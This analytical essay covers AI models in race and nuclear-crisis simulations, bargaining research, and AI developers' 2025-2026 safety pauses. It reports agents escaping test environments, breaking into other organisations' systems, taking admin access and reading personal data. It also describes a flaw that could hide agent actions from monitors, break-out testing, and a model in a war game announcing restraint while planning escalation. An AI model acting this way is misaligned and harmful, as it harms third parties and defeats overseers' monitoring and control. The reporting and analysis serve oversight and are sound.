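A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Several are small, inexpensive versions rather than their developers' strongest models. The table compares the seven models with the people in the earlier experiment. The last column gives the fact about the race that best predicted a player's choices after the first round.

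| Player | Cut corners in the first five rounds | Best predictor of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
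| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average rate of carelessness, but it did not reproduce the range of ways in which people behave. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races by 11 common patterns of play, people showed all 11, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none. Claude Opus 5 used only two patterns.

The models also differed in how they responded to risk. A theoretical version of the game, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts that behaviour will change abruptly as risk rises. With its standard settings, players cut corners in 99 per cent of choices at the lowest risk level, 98 per cent at the middle level and 2 per cent at the highest. People showed no such abrupt change, but Claude Opus 5 did, cutting corners in almost every round at the lowest level and almost never at the highest.

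Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano cut corners in 16 per cent of its choices with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so in 84 to 87 per cent of its choices. Neither model cut corners steadily more often as the number of companies grew, although the theory of short races predicts that more competitors make safe work harder to sustain.

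These races are a poor test of that prediction, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies shared four points of income each round regardless of their number, and safe work cost each company one point. If everyone worked safely, each company gained a third of a point per round in a race of three, broke even in a race of four, and lost a fifth of a point in a race of five. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, so chance could account for some of the differences.

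In these larger races, GPT-5-nano showed some sign of taking more risks when it was behind. It cut corners in 20 per cent of choices when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33 per cent when it was last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, with rates of 63 per cent when it was leading or tied and 50 per cent when it was last. Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, that carelessness helps put players in the lead.

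### A nuclear crisis with a deadline

Players in the race game could not foresee when it would end. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied language models in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline that the models knew about. The other nine were open-ended, up to a maximum of 40 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers.

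Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the model whose choice was replaced knew.

| Model | Open-ended games, won–lost | Games with a deadline, won–lost |
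|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

The table leaves out three games in which a model played against itself.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most under a deadline. In open-ended games it promised restraint and kept to it, and its rivals took advantage. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of those games, but in every game with a deadline. Claude's behaviour changed much less, and in both kinds of game it typically went no further than threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The simulation reached all-out nuclear war three times, always in a game with a deadline. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it.

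GPT-5.2's record of restraint misled its rivals. In one game it held back for 18 turns, sometimes announcing stronger action than it took. On the last turn, Gemini forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose an extensive nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war. A developer's record of kept promises could mislead a rival in the same way if the promises all date from when the end of the race was years away.

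The deadline in these games shortened the models' planning horizon but not their deliberation, since they went through the same steps each turn with or without a deadline. A known last turn removes the fear of what the rival will do next. It also makes defeat certain for a player who is losing, so that player has little to lose from a desperate gamble. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory after 11 turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

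Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the games' stories. Several of the deadline games were about the survival of a regime or fear of a first strike, while most open-ended games were about an alliance or a shift in the balance of power. Higher stakes might explain part of GPT-5.2's change. Payne thinks the deadline is the likelier cause because the model behaved similarly across different stories. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only four open-ended games and eight deadline games against other models. Playing each story both with and without a deadline would be a better test.

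Threats seldom restrained the other side. The opponent stepped back only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level move, which could be anything from an alert to an attack. Credibility didn't reliably prevent escalation either. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible and reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. These are single games, but they illustrate why believing a rival helps only if the rival has committed to something safe.

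### Are the models a guide to leaders?

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, whereas no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, but he notes that 80 years without nuclear use may partly reflect luck. He cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

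No model chose a concession in any game, which is a more specific reason for doubt. The list included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender. The Cuban Missile Crisis, by contrast, ended with concessions on both sides.

Prompts can also strongly affect how models play. Payne's instructions gave the fictional leaders personalities and described one leader as highly tolerant of risk. In the race game, Pham and colleagues found that describing the executive as the most risk-loving type rather than the most cautious raised corner-cutting by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with how they played. A model's apparent strategic character may therefore come partly from how its prompt describes its role.

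A model may also make sensible-looking moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Larger models may do much better, so the result is mainly a reason to test them the same way before treating their choices as strategy.

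Both studies are more useful as evidence about AI systems themselves. Defence ministries are already exploring how AI could help them make decisions in a crisis, and a model that seems restrained when it has plenty of time could give different advice as a deadline approaches.

### Deadlines in human bargaining

People often reach agreement only just before a deadline. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found that agreements clustered near the end of the time allowed. This pattern was more consistent across different versions of their experiments than other features of the bargaining were. In one sample of court cases that Williams described in 1983, 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before the trial, including 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

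One explanation is that if neither side loses anything by delaying, each has a strategic reason to wait, because whoever makes the last possible offer leaves the other side to choose between accepting it and getting nothing. The approaching end causes this waiting, which would occur even if both sides had plenty of time to think.

Waiting can also end in no agreement. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* compared bargaining at different levels of time pressure. First offers and concessions were very similar at each level, but under greater pressure more pairs failed to agree, and fewer agreed on an equal split. The increase in failures was larger when the opening offers were further apart. A tighter deadline in such an experiment both brings the end closer and leaves less time to think, so the result combines the effects of both.

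For developers or governments negotiating a limit, a lack of early progress is therefore weak evidence that they will fail. But if they start far apart and the race leaves them little time, they are more likely to end without an agreement, so they have reason to settle definitions and ways to check compliance well before the deadline. The bargainers in the laboratory were dividing a reward, though, and a government that distrusts its rival may have reasons to refuse any deal.

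### Do people cooperate less when hurried?

Experiments on time pressure usually give people a few seconds to make one choice. Many use a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each member is tempted to contribute nothing and still share the benefits.

Early results suggested that haste makes people more generous. *Follow the heart or the head?*, a review from 2015, describes an experiment in which people under time pressure contributed more than people who had to wait before choosing. One interpretation is that cooperation usually benefits people in everyday life, so they cooperate by habit unless they have time to see that selfishness would earn them more in the game. Cone and Rand (2014) found in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed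 Social Dilemmas* that haste increased contributions when they presented the game as a competition, but not when they used the usual cooperative description.

Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, later pointed out that many participants in key studies had ignored the time limits, and that the effect appeared only when researchers excluded those participants. Excluding them can distort the result, because people who answer in time may differ from those who don't. Isler and colleagues' own improved tests still supported the idea that people cooperate by habit.

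*Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* found no effect of time pressure on contributions in an experiment with almost 1,400 people, most of whom kept to the time limits. Those who had to answer within ten seconds took about 6 seconds on average and contributed 6.3 tokens out of 10. Those who had to wait at least ten seconds took about 28 and contributed 6.4.

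More time pressure may reverse the original result. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* objects that people in earlier studies had unlimited time to think while reading the instructions, before the clock started. When its researchers put the instructions and the choice on one screen with a time limit, people cooperated less in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

Together, these studies give no good reason to expect that haste alone will make people keep or break a limit. Their players were also making a fresh choice, whereas a developer near its threshold has already made a promise. A ten-second deadline is a poor model for a board that must decide overnight, and a worse one for the leaders of 1914, who in Holsti's account lost sight of their options over days.

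Time pressure doesn't seem to make people less willing to punish. *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games* found that players took longer to decide to punish someone than to cooperate or defect, but that a time limit hardly changed how often they punished. They punished in 6.3 per cent of their decisions with time pressure and 6.5 per cent without it. If developers behave similarly, one with little time to study an apparent breach may still retaliate, even if it has misread its rival's actions.

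## What AI developers did when their limits came due

Between early 2025 and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed work for safety reasons at least seven times. Only the first case clearly followed from a threshold the company had written down beforehand. In every case, the company itself decided when to proceed.

| What stopped | Ground for stopping | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | A written threshold | Almost a week |
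| Anthropic's release of Mythos, February 2026 | Discretion | Four months |
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
| Some of Anthropic's training and cyber evaluations, August 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | An escape during training | 11 days |
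| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Discretion | No stated end |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November 2026 | Discretion | At least six weeks |

### Two limits in 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make a biological weapon. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that at the time rivals were rushing to release their own models and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion.

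Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards for any model that reached ASL-3. If the company couldn't put them in place at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed to test rigorously. He called the decision to delay "painful". After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

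The written rule seems to have helped here, because it gave the staff a question the company had to answer before the release and a consequence if the answer was bad. But the people who answered it worked for the company that wanted to release the model, which is the pressure Karnofsky later described. A company that is willing to wait a week for a test result might not be willing to wait six months because of one.

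Three months later, the ASL-3 limit came due. Anthropic kept its promise about deployment, but only after narrowing the matching security standard. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the old standard would have been hard to meet in time.

### Stopping after an escape

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers. The most serious case was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

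Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July, it reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in an outside partner's test environment left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a different test, in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In all these tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

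Some of the break-ins lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. In one, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and read someone's personal data.

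Anthropic suspended some pre-release cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause in training unreleased models lasted several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet stated security criteria before returning to its previous work.

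Those exit criteria were a small pre-commitment, though an outsider could not have held Anthropic to them. A manager who wanted the engineers back early would have had to show that they had met the criteria, or change the criteria in front of colleagues who knew the original ones.

OpenAI's first pause did not prevent another model from gaining unauthorized internet access. This happened on 20 September, about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It exploited weak filtering in the system that looks up internet addresses to question an outside chatbot, which asked it for more information.

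OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen, which caused confusion about who should act. The company lost time in its response, as the United States had after the Soviet nuclear test of 1961.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Researchers gave the agents code and hints, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired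 the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while evading its monitors.

This was a better test of readiness than waiting, and it found faults. OpenAI still judged the result itself, and it accepts that future models may find other ways out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which also evaluates AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training restarted.

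### Holding back a finished model

A company gives up more by holding back a model it has already built, because it has paid for the training and customers are waiting. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record by saying it had held Mythos back for four months for safety. He wrote that between February and June the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

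If that is accurate, this stop involved the largest sacrifice on the list. It also fits the clause in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy that commits the company to a delay when no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. However, the estimate of the lost lead comes from Amodei, who gave it while answering critics, and a lead over rivals' unreleased models is hard for anyone to measure.

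OpenAI made a comparable decision. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Staff found the problem before release and the company acted on it, although it could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

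### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the November essay that set out his principles for a law, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company had decided its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could yet provide, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic used the delay to work on safety and security. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said AI tools were finding problems on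 this scale across the industry.

The delay covered one large training run. Amodei wrote in a note that smaller-scale research continues and will recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic kept selling and updating its existing models. Separately, it postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could detect and prevent misuse more reliably, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote that holding up models inside and outside the company had led to "costly delays".

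Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. He thinks American models lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimated, a six-week delay now holds back as much progress as a delay of about twelve weeks would have then.

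Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a forecast from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. The group's median estimate is that delaying the training run by six weeks pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay, so the company can start the January run with better methods than it would have had in November.

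In the same model, another of Anthropic's steps has a much larger effect. This is its 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. If the wait continued throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait applies again to each new model and keeps that model out of capabilities research, while the pretraining delay happens only once. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges from a single group's model, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. But the comparison between the two steps depends less on the exact numbers, and it suggests that the pretraining delay, which made the headlines, was the weaker measure.

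Anthropic's reasons were also partly commercial. In listing documents filed on 26 October, it had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Theft could give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it, but it could also destroy much of what the shareholders own, so even a company that cared only about profit might have delayed.

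The stock market gives no clear measure of the cost. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, says the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that a major index provider was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

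### What rivals could see

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, one firm's stop can lead another to stop, but only if the second firm learns about it. Anthropic announced its August measures on 31 August, several weeks after they began. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't say so until 23 October. For those 22 days, twice the length of the pause itself, its rivals could reasonably have believed that the pause was still on.

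Other developers have also been slow to report incidents. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May. KTVU says Google made the disclosure after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A rival deciding how far to trust a pause would want to know about such failures much sooner.

Visible pauses also didn't stop all other developers from releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to pause. Despite its own delay, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and the Chinese model that nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on one index came out the same month.

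This is weak evidence against the idea that one developer's restraint can lead another to hold back. OpenAI stopped to repair its own systems and was always going to restart once they were fixed. Rivals therefore had no restraint to match and could treat the stop like any other interruption to a competitor's work. Anthropic's November delay was closer to an invitation to hold back, because Amodei announced it together with a call for shared limits. OpenAI's leaders responded with their proposal for future limits.

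The November delay is also hard to check. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know it had happened, since outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see pretraining start. A reader of the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

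The one external reason to believe the announcement is that a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic probably did move something. The listing documents tied Anthropic's hands a little, in Fearon's sense, but they only committed it to describe its decision accurately. A company can meet that requirement by truthfully announcing that it has changed its mind.

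A third reader expected Anthropic to keep its word until the last few months before superintelligence, because faking a pause earlier would lose trust for a small gain. If this argument about short horizons is right, honest pauses in 2026 are limited evidence of what the company would do when it thought the race was nearly over.

### Was this discretion working?

Supporters of discretion can point out that in six of the seven cases, a company held back without a written threshold that clearly required it to. No board had to define a dangerous model years in advance, and the companies could respond to the faults they found. OpenAI's stop in September, for example, dealt with a gap in its network filtering that a capability threshold might not have caught. Amodei claims that Anthropic's record, including times when it gave up revenue or much of its lead, supports its strategy.

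But the stops after break-ins are a poor test of restraint. A company whose agents are attacking strangers may face lawsuits, angry customers and investigators, so it has reasons to stop them even if it cares little about long-term safety. Restraint in a race is harder when continuing looks profitable and the danger is still uncertain. The holds on Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra and the November delay come closer to that situation, but outsiders know least about what the company gave up in those cases.

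The record also leaves out decisions to carry on. If a company's staff raised a concern in private and its managers overruled them, there was no pause to count. Bloomberg's reporting made the delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet public. A list of announced pauses can therefore show that discretion sometimes led to restraint, but not how often.

The stops were mostly short, as the critics say. Among those with a known end, only the hold on Mythos lasted longer than several weeks. Short pauses may have been all that the problems required, and 11 days of repairs could be more useful than a year of waiting. OpenAI's experience makes this harder to assume, because the company ended its first pause after judging that it was ready, and a model escaped about three weeks later. OpenAI caught the escape quickly, and nobody has reported serious harm from it, but an outside body that could keep the run on hold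 might have asked for the break-out tests in August.

Tech Trenches objects most to the conditions for ending Anthropic's delay. Anthropic had earlier supported a slowdown only if every rival joined in. The new delay doesn't depend on rivals, but it lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, and Amodei says the company will extend it if that hasn't happened by January. He hasn't published a test that outsiders could use in January to judge whether the company should wait longer.

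Amodei's larger promise, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, has the same gap. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover this, or why he expects that he would then stop. The promise has no capability threshold, deadline or outside judge, so it binds Anthropic less tightly than its 2023 policy did. Anthropic will face a smaller version of this problem in January. The restricted clusters may be ready by then, which would make the choice easy. If they aren't, and a rival has just released a stronger model, Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend a delay that nobody else can require it to keep.
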